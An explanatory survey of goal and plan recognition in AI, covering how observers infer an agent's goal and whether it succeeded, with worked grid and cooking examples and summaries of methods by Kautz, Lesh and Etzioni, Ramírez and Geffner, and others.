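# Inferring whether an agent achieved its goal from its observed actions

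## What has to be inferred, and from what evidence?

Goal recognition means inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its observed actions. The agent can be a person, a robot or a computer program. Plan recognition is broader, because the observer also tries to infer the sequence of actions the agent intends to use to reach its goal. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often treat both as the reverse of planning, which starts with a goal and searches for actions to achieve it. The conference tutorial *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)* (Mirsky, Keren and Geib, 2026) traces the problem to a 1978 paper by Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, who placed it between psychology and AI. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) lists uses including crime detection, elderly care, education and traffic monitoring.

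An observer may also want to know whether the agent succeeded, which is a separate inference from what the agent wanted. A neighbour who watches a man try three keys in a door and then walk away can tell that he wanted to open it and has good reason to think he failed. If the neighbour had looked away after the first key, the man's goal would still be clear, but there would be very little evidence of whether he achieved it. Most research on goal recognition concerns only what the agent wanted.

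### States, actions, plans and goals

Both inferences use vocabulary from automated planning. A state is the set of facts true of the world at a given moment. In the version that Pereira and colleagues use, any fact not listed in the state counts as false. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Each action also has a cost. Classical planning, the simplest branch of the field, commonly sets this cost at 1 for every action, so a plan's cost is the number of actions in it.

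A goal condition is the set of facts that must be true for a goal to count as achieved. It usually leaves most facts about the world unspecified. For example, "the cup is on the table" is true in many states, and an agent with that goal has succeeded in any of them. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state where the goal condition holds. It is optimal if no other plan for the same goal has a lower total of the quantity being minimized, such as time or number of actions.

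In this example, an agent starts at (0,0), the bottom left cell of a five-by-five grid. Coordinates give the number of cells to the right, then the number of cells up. The agent moves one cell at a time, left, right, up or down, and every move costs 1. Its goal is to reach one of three cells, A at (4,0), B at (0,4) or C at (4,4).

```
4   B   .   .   .   C
3   .   .   .   .   .
2   .   .   .   .   .
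1   .   .   .   .   .
0  start .   .   .   A
    0   1   2   3   4
```

Here a state is the cell where the agent stands. The precondition for moving right is that there is a cell to the right, and the effect is that the agent moves from its old cell to that one. The goal condition for A is that the agent is at (4,0). Planners test a goal condition in the state where the plan ends, so an agent that passes through A on its way to C has not achieved A. The observer knows the layout, the starting cell and the three candidate goals, but not which goal the agent has.

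### What the observer gets to see

The evidence is an observation sequence, which records what the observer saw, in order. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026), the observations can be actions, such as cooking, or changes of state, such as a change of location. Work on classical planning commonly uses a narrower convention. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) show the observer only some of the agent's actions, in the right order, and never the world itself.

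Observed sequences can be incomplete or wrong. Suppose the agent's full plan is the five actions a, b, c, d, e. An observer who records only a and then d has a partial observation sequence. The sequence d, a, c does not fit the plan because its actions are out of order. In the sequence a, b, c, d, e, g, the final g is noise, an action that was never part of the plan, perhaps recorded because a sensor misfired. Gusmão and colleagues exclude noise from their problem but allow missing actions at any position.

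Such a record doesn't show where actions are missing, which makes success harder to judge. In an example from Pereira and colleagues, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. The agent clears the D and puts it on the table, stacks the E on it, then picks up the R and puts it on top. Someone who sees all of this can tell that the word is RED. The researchers remove the last action from the record to show that this makes the goal harder to infer. The missing action also leaves the outcome uncertain, because an observer who correctly guesses RED still can't tell whether the agent put the R on the E or dropped it.

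If an observer knows the starting state, sees every action, and each action always has its stated effects, the observer can work out the final state by applying those effects in order. If actions can fail, the result is still uncertain even with a complete record of what the agent attempted.

### Splitting the question in two

Write O for the observation sequence and G for a candidate goal. The probability that the agent achieved its goal is

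**P(achieved | O) = Σ P(G | O) × P(G's condition holds at the end | G, O)**

where the vertical bar means "given" and Σ adds up the products for all the candidate goals. The goal term, P(G | O), is the posterior probability of G, that is, its probability once the observer has taken the observations into account. The outcome term is the probability that G's condition came true, supposing that G was what the agent wanted.

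The formula follows from the rules of probability if the agent has exactly one of the candidate goals. In the grid, the agent succeeded if it wanted A and ended at A, wanted B and ended at B, or wanted C and ended at C. These cases cannot overlap, so their probabilities add up to the probability of success. The probability of each case is the chance that the agent had that goal times the chance that the goal was met if it did.

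Mirsky and colleagues use a running example, adapted from earlier work by Levine and Williams, in which Alice is in a kitchen making either coffee, for which she uses a mug, or juice, for which she uses a glass. To take some invented numbers, suppose an observer sees her take a mug and puts the probability that she wants coffee at 0.9 and juice at 0.1. The coffee grinder is unreliable, so the observer gives her a 0.6 chance of succeeding if she wants coffee and a 0.9 chance if she wants juice. The probability that Alice gets the drink she wants is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.63. If the observer becomes certain that she wants coffee, that probability falls to 0.6. Inferring her goal is therefore different from inferring whether she will achieve it, since becoming more certain of the goal can make success look less likely.

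The sum depends on having the right list of candidate goals. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) defines the candidates as exhaustive and mutually exclusive, meaning that the true goal is on the list and the agent has only one of them. If the true goal is missing, the observer spreads all the probability over goals the agent never had, and the sum describes the wrong goals. Exclusivity fails when an agent pursues two goals at once. In *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, Kautz (1991) describes someone who gets a gun and then goes to a bank. The person could be planning a robbery, or could be going hunting and stopping on the way to cash a cheque. Under Kautz's theory, the observer infers a robbery by default, because the theory explains the observations with as few separate plans as possible, but drops that inference if they know that no robbery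 is taking place. In the formula above, the observer can handle such cases by adding "hunt and cash a cheque" as a single candidate goal, though this makes the list longer. Mirsky and colleagues still count agents with more than one goal among the field's open challenges.

The sum becomes simpler when the observer knows more. If the observer knows the goal, that goal has posterior probability 1 and every other goal has probability 0, so only one outcome term remains. This is roughly the position of someone who has delegated a task and trusts the agent to be pursuing it. If the observer sees the final state instead, each outcome term is 1 if that state satisfies the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of success is then the combined probability of the goals that the final state satisfies. For example, an observer who sees the agent at rest in cell A only has to infer whether A was the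 goal, and the fact that the agent stopped there is some evidence about this. An observer who knows both the goal and the final state has nothing left to infer and can check whether the state satisfies the goal.

The standard formulation of goal recognition has no term for the outcome. Pereira and colleagues, following Ramírez and Geffner's work of 2009 and 2010, define the problem so that every observed action belongs to a valid plan that leads to the hidden goal. This excludes agents whose plans could never have worked. Kautz explicitly made the same restriction, listing whether the agent may attempt erroneous plans as one way recognition problems differ and then limiting his theory to correct plans.

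The test problems have the same restriction. Gusmão and colleagues used problems made by deleting random actions from complete plans. They tested, among other methods, a recogniser that looks for actions that every plan for a given goal must contain. Over four planning domains, it included the true goal among its top-scoring candidates in about 45 per cent of problems when given a tenth of the plan, and in about 99 per cent when given all of it. These figures measure how evidence narrows down a goal, but not how well the method would detect a failure, because every problem comes from a plan that works.

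### The agent's goal and the task it was given

When a principal (whoever assigns the task) gives an agent a task, an observer has to check both the agent's own goal condition and the condition the principal had in mind. Suppose the principal sends the grid agent to C, but the agent wants to be at A, walks there and stops. It has achieved its goal without completing the task. Conversely, an agent sent to A but heading for C may break down at A on the way, which completes the task by accident but leaves the agent's own goal unachieved.

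Writing T for the assigned task, the probability that the task was completed is

**P(T's condition holds at the end | O) = Σ P(G | O) × P(T's condition holds at the end | G, O)**

The goal term is the same as before, but the condition tested at the end is now T's for every candidate goal. A principal who can see the final state can check T's condition directly and ignore the agent's goal. Otherwise the goal matters, because an agent that wanted something else has probably spent the unseen part of its time on that. The principal knows what the task was from having delegated it, but it is a further assumption that the agent adopted it as its own goal. The sum reduces to a single term, as described above for a trusted agent, only under that assumption.

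People use the same words for both in everyday language, especially "intent". Mirsky and colleagues advise against the term "intent recognition" for a similar reason. They note that some philosophers use "intent" for a commitment to carrying out a plan, while others use it for a mental state that combines a desire with beliefs about how to satisfy it. In military usage, it can mean what the senior officer wanted to happen, so a soldier can fulfil the intent of an operation without personally wanting that outcome.

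### Whether the agent knows it is being watched

How an observer should read an action depends on whether the agent chose it with an observer in mind. The literature distinguishes three settings, and Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, defines them side by side:

- **Keyhole recognition:** the agent is unaware that anyone is trying to recognise its goal.
- **Intended recognition:** the agent is aware of it and usually cooperates.
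- **Obstructed recognition:** the agent is aware of it and deliberately gets in the way. Other authors call this adversarial recognition.

Kautz credits the terms "keyhole" and "intended" to Cohen, Perrault and Allen, who were interested in conversation. Their *Beyond question answering* (1982) proposed question-answering systems that would recognise a user's unstated plans and plan a helpful response. The intended setting suits such systems because people who ask questions generally want to be understood, but it is a poor fit when the observer is, in the words of *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013), "simply watching normal actions by the agent".

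Awareness and cooperation are separate matters, and Masters and Vered (2021) ask about each in *What's the Context?*, a survey of the assumptions behind goal recognition. An agent can know that it is being observed and not care. Mirsky and colleagues include both this agent and an unaware one in the keyhole setting, which seems right, because the observer assumes only that being observed doesn't affect the agent's choices. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) gives the example of a drone watching ground targets from high altitude, and acknowledges that this assumption limits where its method applies.

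*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a 2017 survey, reported that the vast majority of plan recognition methods at that time assumed keyhole recognition. It is also the easiest setting to reason about, since the observer can treat each action as only a step towards the goal. In the other two settings, the agent also chooses its actions to influence what the observer infers. A cooperative agent going to C might mix upward and rightward steps from the start, so that nobody thinks it is going to A or B. An obstructive agent might walk along the bottom edge for as long as it can, so that it seems to be going to A. Mirsky and colleagues describe 2017 planning work in which Masters and Sardina compute paths that hide the agent's destination for as long as possible.

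The setting also affects the evidence about success. In the keyhole setting, an agent stops when it has finished or given up, not to signal anything to an observer. A cooperative agent can announce that it is done, which helps if the announcement is true. An obstructive agent can pause in cell A so that the observer concludes it has arrived, then move on to C when nobody is looking.

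## Which goals could explain the observed actions?

An observer can narrow down a list of candidate goals without using probabilities, by working out which ones could have led the agent to act as it did. Every other goal has a goal term of 0 in the formula above. In 1986, Henry Kautz and James Allen worked from the observed actions to activities that would explain them. Lesh and Etzioni instead started with every goal on the list, in 1995, and deleted the ones that the actions ruled out.

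### The smallest set of activities

Kautz and Allen defined plan recognition as finding the smallest set of top-level activities that explains every observed action. An activity is top-level if it isn't a step in a larger one. Their method needs a plan library, which is a prewritten description of the activities agents carry out and the steps in each. According to *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, Kautz and Allen's article has framed discussion of the problem ever since.

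Kautz later worked out the theory in full, with cooking as one of his examples. The small library below is a simplified version of his, and some of its steps belong to two dishes.

| Top-level activity | Steps |
|---|---|
| Spaghetti marinara | Make spaghetti, boil it, make marinara sauce |
| Spaghetti pesto | Make spaghetti, boil it, make pesto |
| Chicken marinara | Cook chicken, make marinara sauce |

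Suppose the observer sees a cook make marinara sauce. The library lists two dishes that include it, spaghetti marinara and chicken marinara. Everyone who prepares either dish makes the sauce, but someone could also make the sauce for a dish that isn't listed. The observer therefore has to assume that the library is complete to conclude that the cook is making one of the two. Next, the cook makes spaghetti, which by the same reasoning belongs to spaghetti marinara or spaghetti pesto.

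The cook could still be making chicken marinara and spaghetti pesto side by side. As in the example of the gun and the bank, the observer prefers the explanation with the fewest top-level activities, which here is spaghetti marinara because it explains both observations on its own. If the observer knows that the cook isn't making spaghetti marinara, the smallest explanation is that the cook is making the other two dishes.

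When several explanations are equally small, the observer concludes only what they have in common. A cook who has only made spaghetti so far could be preparing either spaghetti dish. Both dishes involve boiling the spaghetti, so the observer can predict that step without knowing which one the cook is preparing.

The same reasoning can separate tasks that overlap in time. Kautz describes a computer user who copies the file "foo" to "bar", copies "jack" to "sprat", and then deletes "foo". In his library, people copy a file either to rename it, in which case they then delete the original, or to back it up before editing it, in which case they later delete the backup. No single activity includes both copies, so the user must be doing at least two things. The user deleted the original from the first copy, so they were renaming "foo" to "bar". The second copy could still be for either purpose.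 At this point, a help system could tell the user about the command that renames a file in one step.

The explanation with the fewest activities isn't always the most likely one. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* argues that Kautz and Allen's theory ignores how common each activity is, so it can't choose between a common activity and a rare one if both explain the observations. The theory also has no way to represent that an action hasn't happened yet. In the paper's example, the operator of a space station opens an access panel and starts a generator. Both actions are steps in increasing the power supply and in producing more oxygen, but producing oxygen also requires starting the oxygen generator. If the operator does other things and never starts it, the observer should become more confident that the aim was power, but under Kautz and Allen's theory the two explanations remain tied. Missing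 actions also matter for judging success, because the absence of the last step may be the only sign that an agent abandoned its plan.

### Ruling goals out

Lesh and Etzioni's program doesn't need a list of activities and their steps. Its inputs are a list of goals, the preconditions and effects of each available action, the actions observed so far, and whatever the observer knows about the agent's beliefs. A goal stays on the list if there is at least one plan for it that meets these conditions:

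- The plan begins with the observed actions, in order.
- The plan could achieve the goal in some state of the world that fits the agent's known beliefs.
- Every action in the plan is relevant. This means that it makes true a fact that a later action or the goal requires, and nothing in between undoes it.

In their example, a user types commands in Unix, an operating system. She first moves to the directory "/papers". This rules out the goals of reading her mail and finding a free printer, since changing directory helps with neither. She then lists the files in the directory. She could still want to know how much memory the directory uses. There is a quicker command for that, but she might be planning to look up the size of each file and add them together. The method assumes that agents avoid useless actions, but not that they choose the best ones. Finally, she searches the file "paper.tex"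 for the word "motivating". This rules out the memory goal and the goal of finding a file named "paper.tex", because searching inside the file helps with neither. She could still be looking for a file that contains "motivating".

Checking every possible plan would take too long, so the program uses a graph. It first links every action to every other action and to every goal, then removes each link where it can show that the first item could not contribute to the second. It deletes a goal when some observed action no longer has a chain of links leading to that goal. This procedure never deletes a goal that meets the conditions above, but it can fail to delete one that doesn't. In Lesh and Etzioni's experiments, it deleted every goal that it should have.

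The condition about beliefs makes the method cautious about ruling out goals. The observer can supply whatever they know of the agent's beliefs, and Lesh and Etzioni supplied none in their experiments. Each added belief can only rule out more goals. For example, if the agent believes that a fact is false and that no action can make it true, the program deletes any goal that requires that fact. Since a plan only has to work in some state that fits the agent's beliefs, the program also allows for plans that would fail in the actual state of the world. The agent could therefore have been pursuing any goal that remains, even one it couldn't have achieved. The method doesn't cover agents who are wrong about what their actions do, which Martha Pollack had studied separately.

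To test the program, Lesh and Etzioni gave it a list of 249 kinds of goal and asked students to carry out tasks in Unix. The program took an average of 1.4 seconds of computing time per action on a workstation of the period. The table shows how many goals were left after the last action.

| Task given to the students | Goals left out of 249 |
|---|---|
| Find a file named "core" | More than half |
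| Find a file that contains "motivating" and has a name ending in ".tex" | 37 |
| Find a machine with a low load, and find out whether Etzioni is logged in to another | 1 |
| Compress all the large files in part of the file system | 15 |

Many goals remained possible because common actions serve many purposes. The students looking for "core" only changed directory and listed files until they found it, and those two commands could contribute to almost any goal that involves files. Most of the goals on the list therefore remained possible even given a complete record of a successful search. The list also included pairs of goals. What the students did to compress files was consistent with also wanting, for example, a free printer, so 14 pairs that included the compression task remained possible along with the task itself.

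The goals that the actions haven't ruled out can still be informative if they have something in common. In the "motivating" task, all 37 remaining goals involved finding a file that contained some word. The program established this after an average of four actions. That was about 12 actions before the students finished, which would leave time for an assistant to help.

The rule against irrelevant actions can exclude too few goals or too many. Lesh and Etzioni point out that in a complete model of the world, most actions can contribute to most goals. Moving to "/papers" could help someone find a free printer if a file there contained printer names. But if a user returns to her home directory out of habit, the program may reject her real goal. Lesh and Etzioni also leave open what to do when a command fails, and how to tell when an agent has finished one task and started another. Hong's later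 Goal Graph method does try to identify which goals the observed actions have achieved.

### Activities with many possible orders

Real activities often have steps that the agent can take in any order, and agents often switch between activities. A hierarchical task network (HTN) represents this by giving each large task one or more methods, which break it into subtasks and specify any constraints on their order. An HTN planner replaces tasks with subtasks until only actions are left, and checks that each action's preconditions hold when the agent takes it.

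A plan grammar, a similar idea from the study of language, treats an activity as a sentence and its actions as words, so recognising a plan is like parsing a sentence. This works less well when the order of the actions can vary. For example, to reduce power use on the space station, the operator has to open a panel and then switch off two experiments in either order. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* points out that partly ordered steps like these make the grammar explode in size, and that parsing also works poorly on interleaved plans.

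Its own solution models how the agent carries out its plans. At any moment, the agent has a set of pending actions, which are the ones it could take next. When it takes one, any actions that this makes possible join the set. The set contains actions from all the agent's current activities, so the model needs no special rule for switching between them. The observer reasons backwards from the actions the agent took to the activities that would have made those actions pending.

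Christopher Geib and Robert Goldman, two of the paper's three authors, published PHATT, a recogniser based on plan grammars, in 2009. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes PHATT as one of several systems that track the probability of each goal while reasoning over a plan library. The 2026 work draws on these systems' models of how agents carry out plans.

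Höller, Behnke and colleagues showed in *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning* (2018) that an unmodified HTN planner can recognise goals. They add a new task at the top of the hierarchy, which the planner can replace with any of the candidate goals. To ensure that every valid plan contains the observed actions in the right order, they make each observed action depend on an artificial fact that only the previous observed action can make true. If the planner finds a plan, the goal it chose at the top is one that explains the observations. When the observer may have missed some actions, the planner can insert others between the observed ones.

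A candidate goal in this approach can consist of several tasks. If the tasks have no fixed order, their steps can be interleaved. Höller and colleagues tested this on Kitchen, a set of cooking problems with more than 1,000 possible combinations of courses. One three-course meal had more than 2 × 10³⁷ possible orders of the actions, far too many to list in a library.

The planner found an explanation for 99 per cent of the Kitchen problems when it had a complete record of the actions up to that point, and for 85 per cent when a fifth of the observations were missing. These figures include explanations with the wrong goal. Some goals were impossible to confirm. For example, if a cook has made a starter and a main course, they could be finished or about to make a dessert. In Monroe, a set of emergency response problems, one goal was to provide heat for a particular person. The actions show only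 the person's location, so if several people are there, the observer can't tell who the heat is for.

### Ranking the explanations

Höller and colleagues' recogniser returns one explanation and tends to choose a short plan, which Zhang and colleagues argue can favour the wrong goal. Suppose soup can be made in 4 steps or 6, and stew only in 7. If the observed actions fit only the 6-step and 7-step plans, the recogniser will tend to choose soup. But a cook who wanted soup would probably have used the 4-step plan, whereas a cook who wanted stew would have acted as observed. For each goal, Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan overall.

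Their model calculates a posterior probability for each goal from a description of how that goal could lead to the observations. In the model, the agent chooses methods for breaking down its task, then repeatedly picks at random from the available actions. The observer sees some or all of these actions but doesn't know how far through the plan the agent is. The calculation includes every possible amount of progress, including completion, but only to work out the probability of each goal.

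To save time, the program ranks at most five candidate goals. The table shows how often it identified the correct goal in Kitchen when no observations were missing.

| Share of the plan observed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier recogniser, single answer | 6.0% | 32.6% | 80.9% | 91.5% |
| Probabilistic model, top answer | 10.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% | 80.3% |
| Probabilistic model, right goal in top three | 19.8% | 71.8% | 97.4% | 96.3% |

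Zhang and colleagues emphasise the top-three results, but these compare three guesses with one. When each method had a single guess, the new model did better early in the plan and worse later on. With a fifth of the observations missing, it fell further behind, scoring 66 per cent against 86 per cent at the latest stage. Zhang and colleagues attribute the later results to the test plans, which they say have the lowest possible cost and so suit cost-based methods. This may not be the whole explanation, because Höller and colleagues made their Kitchen plans with a planner that doesn't guarantee the lowest-cost plan. The new model was also slower, averaging 23.9 seconds per problem compared with 5.1.

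The ranking seems most useful when the observer has seen little and can act on a shortlist. In Monroe, with a tenth of the plan observed, the model's top three goals included the right one in 65 per cent of problems, while the earlier recogniser's single answer was right in 30 per cent. Both reached 100 per cent with 30 per cent of the plan observed, although Zhang and colleagues had left out the problems that took the earlier recogniser longest.

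Probabilities should also make a recogniser more tolerant of stray actions. Zhang and colleagues took a problem in which a cook was making spaghetti carbonara and added an action in which the cook put milk in another pan. The earlier recogniser inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When the cook instead put spaghetti in a third pan, it returned no explanation. In theory, Zhang and colleagues' own model would treat the extra action as unrelated and keep carbonara as a possibility. They couldn't test this directly because they had no planner that could insert actions from outside the hierarchy.

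### Plans that nobody wrote down

A library contains only the activities that someone thought to include. Kautz acknowledges that his theory can't recognise a new kind of plan, even if the agent has put it together from familiar actions. HTN recognisers have the same limitation when the planner can't add actions from outside the hierarchy. If an agent reaches its goal in a way that isn't in the library, the observer may find no explanation or, as with the vanilla pudding, the wrong one. Lesh and Etzioni's method can recognise new plans because it works from the effects of individual actions, but the goal still has to be on the list of possible goals.

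Failed attempts cause a similar problem, since a library of correct plans may contain nothing that matches them. Kautz suggests adding a top-level activity called "Error", which can account for any single action. This lets the observer dismiss an action as a mistake but doesn't help them work out what the agent was trying to do.

A plan library keeps the search manageable. Kautz chose a fixed library because an observer who builds plans from preconditions and effects has infinitely many to consider. Höller and colleagues add that hierarchies can describe patterns that standard planning models can't, such as a rule that one action must happen exactly as often as another. A hierarchy can also include a procedure that people know works but can't easily explain causally, such as a medical treatment. Libraries suit work that already follows set procedures, like the industrial crisis management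 that motivated *A New Model of Plan Recognition*.

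## How likely is each goal, given the actions?

An observer who has no library of prewritten plans can use a planner to generate plans for each candidate goal, then compare them with what the agent did. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner first used this comparison to rule goals out, and a year later to calculate P(G | O), the posterior probability of each goal.

### Using a planner in place of a library

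*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) assumes that the agent always follows an optimal plan. A goal remains a candidate if at least one of its optimal plans contains the observed actions in the order they were observed. The plan may also contain other actions, which allows for gaps in the observations.

One method checks whether the observed actions could be part of a lowest-cost plan for a goal. It turns the observations into extra goals, using artificial facts like those that Höller and colleagues later used with hierarchies. A plan that achieves the original goal and all the artificial facts must include every observed action in order. The planner finds the lowest cost of achieving the original goal, then checks whether it can achieve the extended goal at the same cost.

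Suppose the observer of the five-by-five grid sees only one move, from (2,0) to (3,0). The agent can reach A in 4 moves and C in 8, and in both cases one of the shortest routes includes that move. The shortest route to B takes 4 moves, but a route that includes the observed move takes 10. The method therefore keeps A and C and rules out B.

The planner can also use a plan library if there is one. In *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing*, written in 2009, Ramírez and Geffner (2016) translate plan libraries into actions with preconditions and effects, so that the same method covers them.

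Because the method assumes perfect rationality, it drops a goal once the agent takes a single unnecessary step towards it, whereas Lesh and Etzioni's program keeps a goal even if the agent's plan for it is poor. The method also doesn't rank the remaining goals, so the observer can't use it to judge whether A or C is more likely.

### Turning costs into probabilities

In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced perfect rationality with a tendency to prefer cheap plans. For each goal, a planner finds the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions in order and the cheapest plan that doesn't. D is the first cost minus the second. The likelihood, which is the probability of the observations if the agent has that goal, is

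**P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × D))**

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and β (beta) is a positive constant that the observer chooses. The formula comes from giving each of the two plans a weight of exp(−β × cost), so that a plan's weight shrinks exponentially as its cost rises. The likelihood is the first plan's share of the combined weight.

Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with the prior probability P(G), which is how likely the goal was before the observer saw anything:

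**P(G | O) = P(O | G) × P(G) / Σ P(O | G′) × P(G′)**

The sum in the denominator covers every candidate goal G′ and makes the posteriors add up to 1.

The table applies this to the single move from (2,0) to (3,0), with β = 1 and equal priors.

| Goal | Cost with the move | Cost without it | D | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0.881 | 0.637 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
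| C | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.361 |

The only shortest route to A runs along the bottom edge. To avoid the observed move, the agent would have to step up a row and come back down, which adds 2 moves. The likelihood is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.881. The three likelihoods add up to 1.383, so A's posterior is 0.881 / 1.383, or 0.637. Different priors can change the ranking. If the agent goes to C twice as often as to either other goal, C's posterior rises to 0.531 and A's falls to 0.468.

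Plans that avoid the observed move distinguish A from C. The move is on a shortest route to both, so requiring the planner to include it lengthens neither route. But avoiding it would add 2 moves to the route to A and none to the route to C, so the move is more likely if the agent is going to A. If every possible plan for a goal contains the observed actions, their likelihood given that goal is 1.

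The probabilistic method also works when agents take detours. In Ramírez and Geffner's example, an agent wanders across an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six goals, and its path doesn't fit an optimal plan for any of them. The 2009 method would have ruled out all six, but the 2010 method gives each a probability, and the agent's true destination becomes the single most likely goal after step 11.

### What beta expresses

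Beta expresses how strongly the observer expects the agent to avoid unnecessary cost. Each extra unit of D divides the odds of the observations by exp(β), which is about 2.7 when β = 1. The table shows how β changes the posteriors in the grid.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.392 | 0.252 | 0.356 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.002 | 0.361 |
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.333 |

With β close to 0, the observer expects the agent to ignore costs, so the agent's actions barely move the posteriors from the priors. A high β rules out B but doesn't determine whether the goal is A or C. D is 0 for C, so C's likelihood is one half for any β, and its posterior never falls below one third.

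This is a crude model of how agents fall short of the best plan. It covers an agent that is somewhat careless about cost, and equally so for every goal. An agent that makes systematic planning errors, for example because it has a false belief about the map, needs a different model.

### What the formula leaves out

Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that their likelihood is an approximation. An exact calculation would add up the probabilities of all the plans for a goal that contain the observations, but theirs uses only the optimal plan that contains them and the optimal plan that doesn't. If a goal has four optimal plans and only one contains the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a probability of a half, although a quarter would be more accurate.

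The difference can be large. Only 5 of the 70 shortest routes from the start of the grid to C include the move from (2,0) to (3,0). An agent that picked one of the 70 routes at random would make that move with probability 5/70, or about 0.07, whereas the formula gives 0.5. The only shortest route to A includes the move, so an observer who counted routes for an agent that always takes a shortest one would put A's posterior at 0.933. Under the cost formula, A's posterior for the same agent approaches 0.667 as β rises.

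With this approximation, further observations can also change the posteriors very little. Suppose the observer sees all four moves from the start to A. D is still −2 for A and 0 for C, and it rises to 8 for B. With β = 1, A's posterior rises only from 0.637 to 0.638, and C's stays at 0.362. Counting the shortest routes would give A a posterior of 0.986, because only 1 of the 70 routes to C follows the whole bottom edge.

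If the agent is now at rest in A, the success formula above makes the probability of success equal to A's posterior, 0.638. The observer has watched the agent walk straight to A and stop there, but the calculation leaves out the stop because the observation sequence contains only the moves. To use the stop as evidence, the observer would need to model how an agent behaves when it arrives.

The 2010 method also requires every action to have a fixed effect and the starting state to be fully known. Ramírez and Geffner later extended it in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* to agents whose actions have uncertain results and who can see only part of the state. Such an agent can choose a sensible action and still not get the result it wanted.

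### How accurate the planning method is

Ramírez and Geffner tested the 2010 method on six sets of problems, with 15 problems for each share of the plan observed. The hidden plans were optimal in every set except Campus and Kitchen. The table gives the results with a planner that finds optimal plans. Each cell shows how often the true goal was among the most likely, with the average number of goals tied for most likely in brackets.

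| Problems (number of candidate goals) | 10% observed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling words with blocks (20) | 100% (6) | 100% (3.25) | 100% (2.23) | 100% (1.27) | 100% (1.13) |
| Moving keys in a grid (7.5 on average) | 75% (1.38) | 100% (1) | 100% (1) | 100% (1) | 100% (1) |
| Computer intrusion (15) | 100% (1.8) | 100% (1.13) | 100% (1) | 100% (1) | 100% (1) |
| Delivering packages (10) | 90% (2.3) | 100% (1.07) | 100% (1.2) | 100% (1) | 100% (1) |
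| Campus, a student's activity (2) | 93% (1.33) | 100% (1) | 100% (1) | 100% (1) | 100% (1) |
| Kitchen, which meal (3) | 88% (1.25) | 93% (1.21) | 100% (1.33) | 100% (1.2) | 100% (1.47) |

The percentages are misleadingly high where many goals tie. In the blocks problems, with a tenth of the plan observed, the true goal always ranked first, but it tied with five others on average. The Kitchen problems, a different set from Höller and colleagues' cooking problems, still had ties at the end. In Kitchen, the observer sees only which objects and appliances the cook uses and has to infer everything else.

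The method was also slow. It needs two plans per goal, so a problem with 20 candidate goals requires 40 runs of the planner. With the optimal planner, each blocks problem took about 1,200 to 2,100 seconds. A faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found took about 53 seconds, but even when the observer saw the whole plan, the true goal was among the most likely in only 73 per cent of the blocks problems. With the faster planner on the other five sets, the true goal always ranked first, occasionally tied, when the observer saw the whole plan. Accurate cost estimates seem to matter most where many goals have similar plans.

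### Faster estimates of cost

Finding an optimal plan can take too long for an observer who has to respond while the agent is still acting. Several methods therefore estimate how well a goal fits the observed actions without solving two planning problems for each goal.

Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina simplified the calculation for agents moving around a map. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza, 2019) describes Masters and Sardina's cost difference as the cost of reaching the goal from the agent's last seen position minus the cost of reaching it from the start. The observer can calculate these costs in advance and look them up. In the grid, the agent was last seen at (3,0), so the difference is 1 − 4 = −3 for A, 7 − 4 = 3 for B and 5 − 8 = −3 for C.

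Maynard and colleagues report practically no loss of accuracy from this simplification. In the grid, though, it makes A and C equally likely, because it leaves out how much harder it would have been for the agent to avoid the observed move. The scores also don't depend on the route, so an agent that wandered to (3,0) gets the same scores as one that went there directly. According to Maynard and colleagues, the method is largely limited to navigation.

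Pereira and colleagues use landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point, instead of calculating plan costs. For example, before an agent can put block A on block B, it must be holding A while nothing is on B. The recogniser works out each goal's landmarks once, then tracks which of them the agent has achieved. Its simplest score is the number of landmarks achieved divided by the number found for that goal.

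A second version gives more weight to landmarks that few goals share. In the earlier example of RED, BED and SAD, an E on top of the D is a landmark for both RED and BED, so it doesn't help distinguish them. An R on top of the E is a landmark only for RED, so it counts for more. Pereira and colleagues also use landmarks as a filter that removes unlikely goals before a slower method compares the rest. They report that their approach is much faster than earlier methods, with comparable and often higher accuracy.

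Landmarks are most useful where agents have few alternatives. In the open grid, the only individual cells that every route to A must visit are the start and A itself, so the agent could get most of the way to A without reaching another landmark. If a wall left only one doorway to A, that doorway would be a landmark. A high score isn't evidence that the agent will finish, because an agent can achieve every landmark except the last and then give up, or undo a fact that the goal still needs.

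*An LP-Based Approach for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi, Miotto and colleagues, 2020) estimates costs with linear programming, a fast method for minimising a total subject to linear constraints. The program calculates how many times a plan would have to use each action, but not the order of the actions. The constraints are conditions that every valid plan meets, including its landmarks. The minimum total can't exceed the cost of the lowest-cost plan, so it is a lower bound on that cost.

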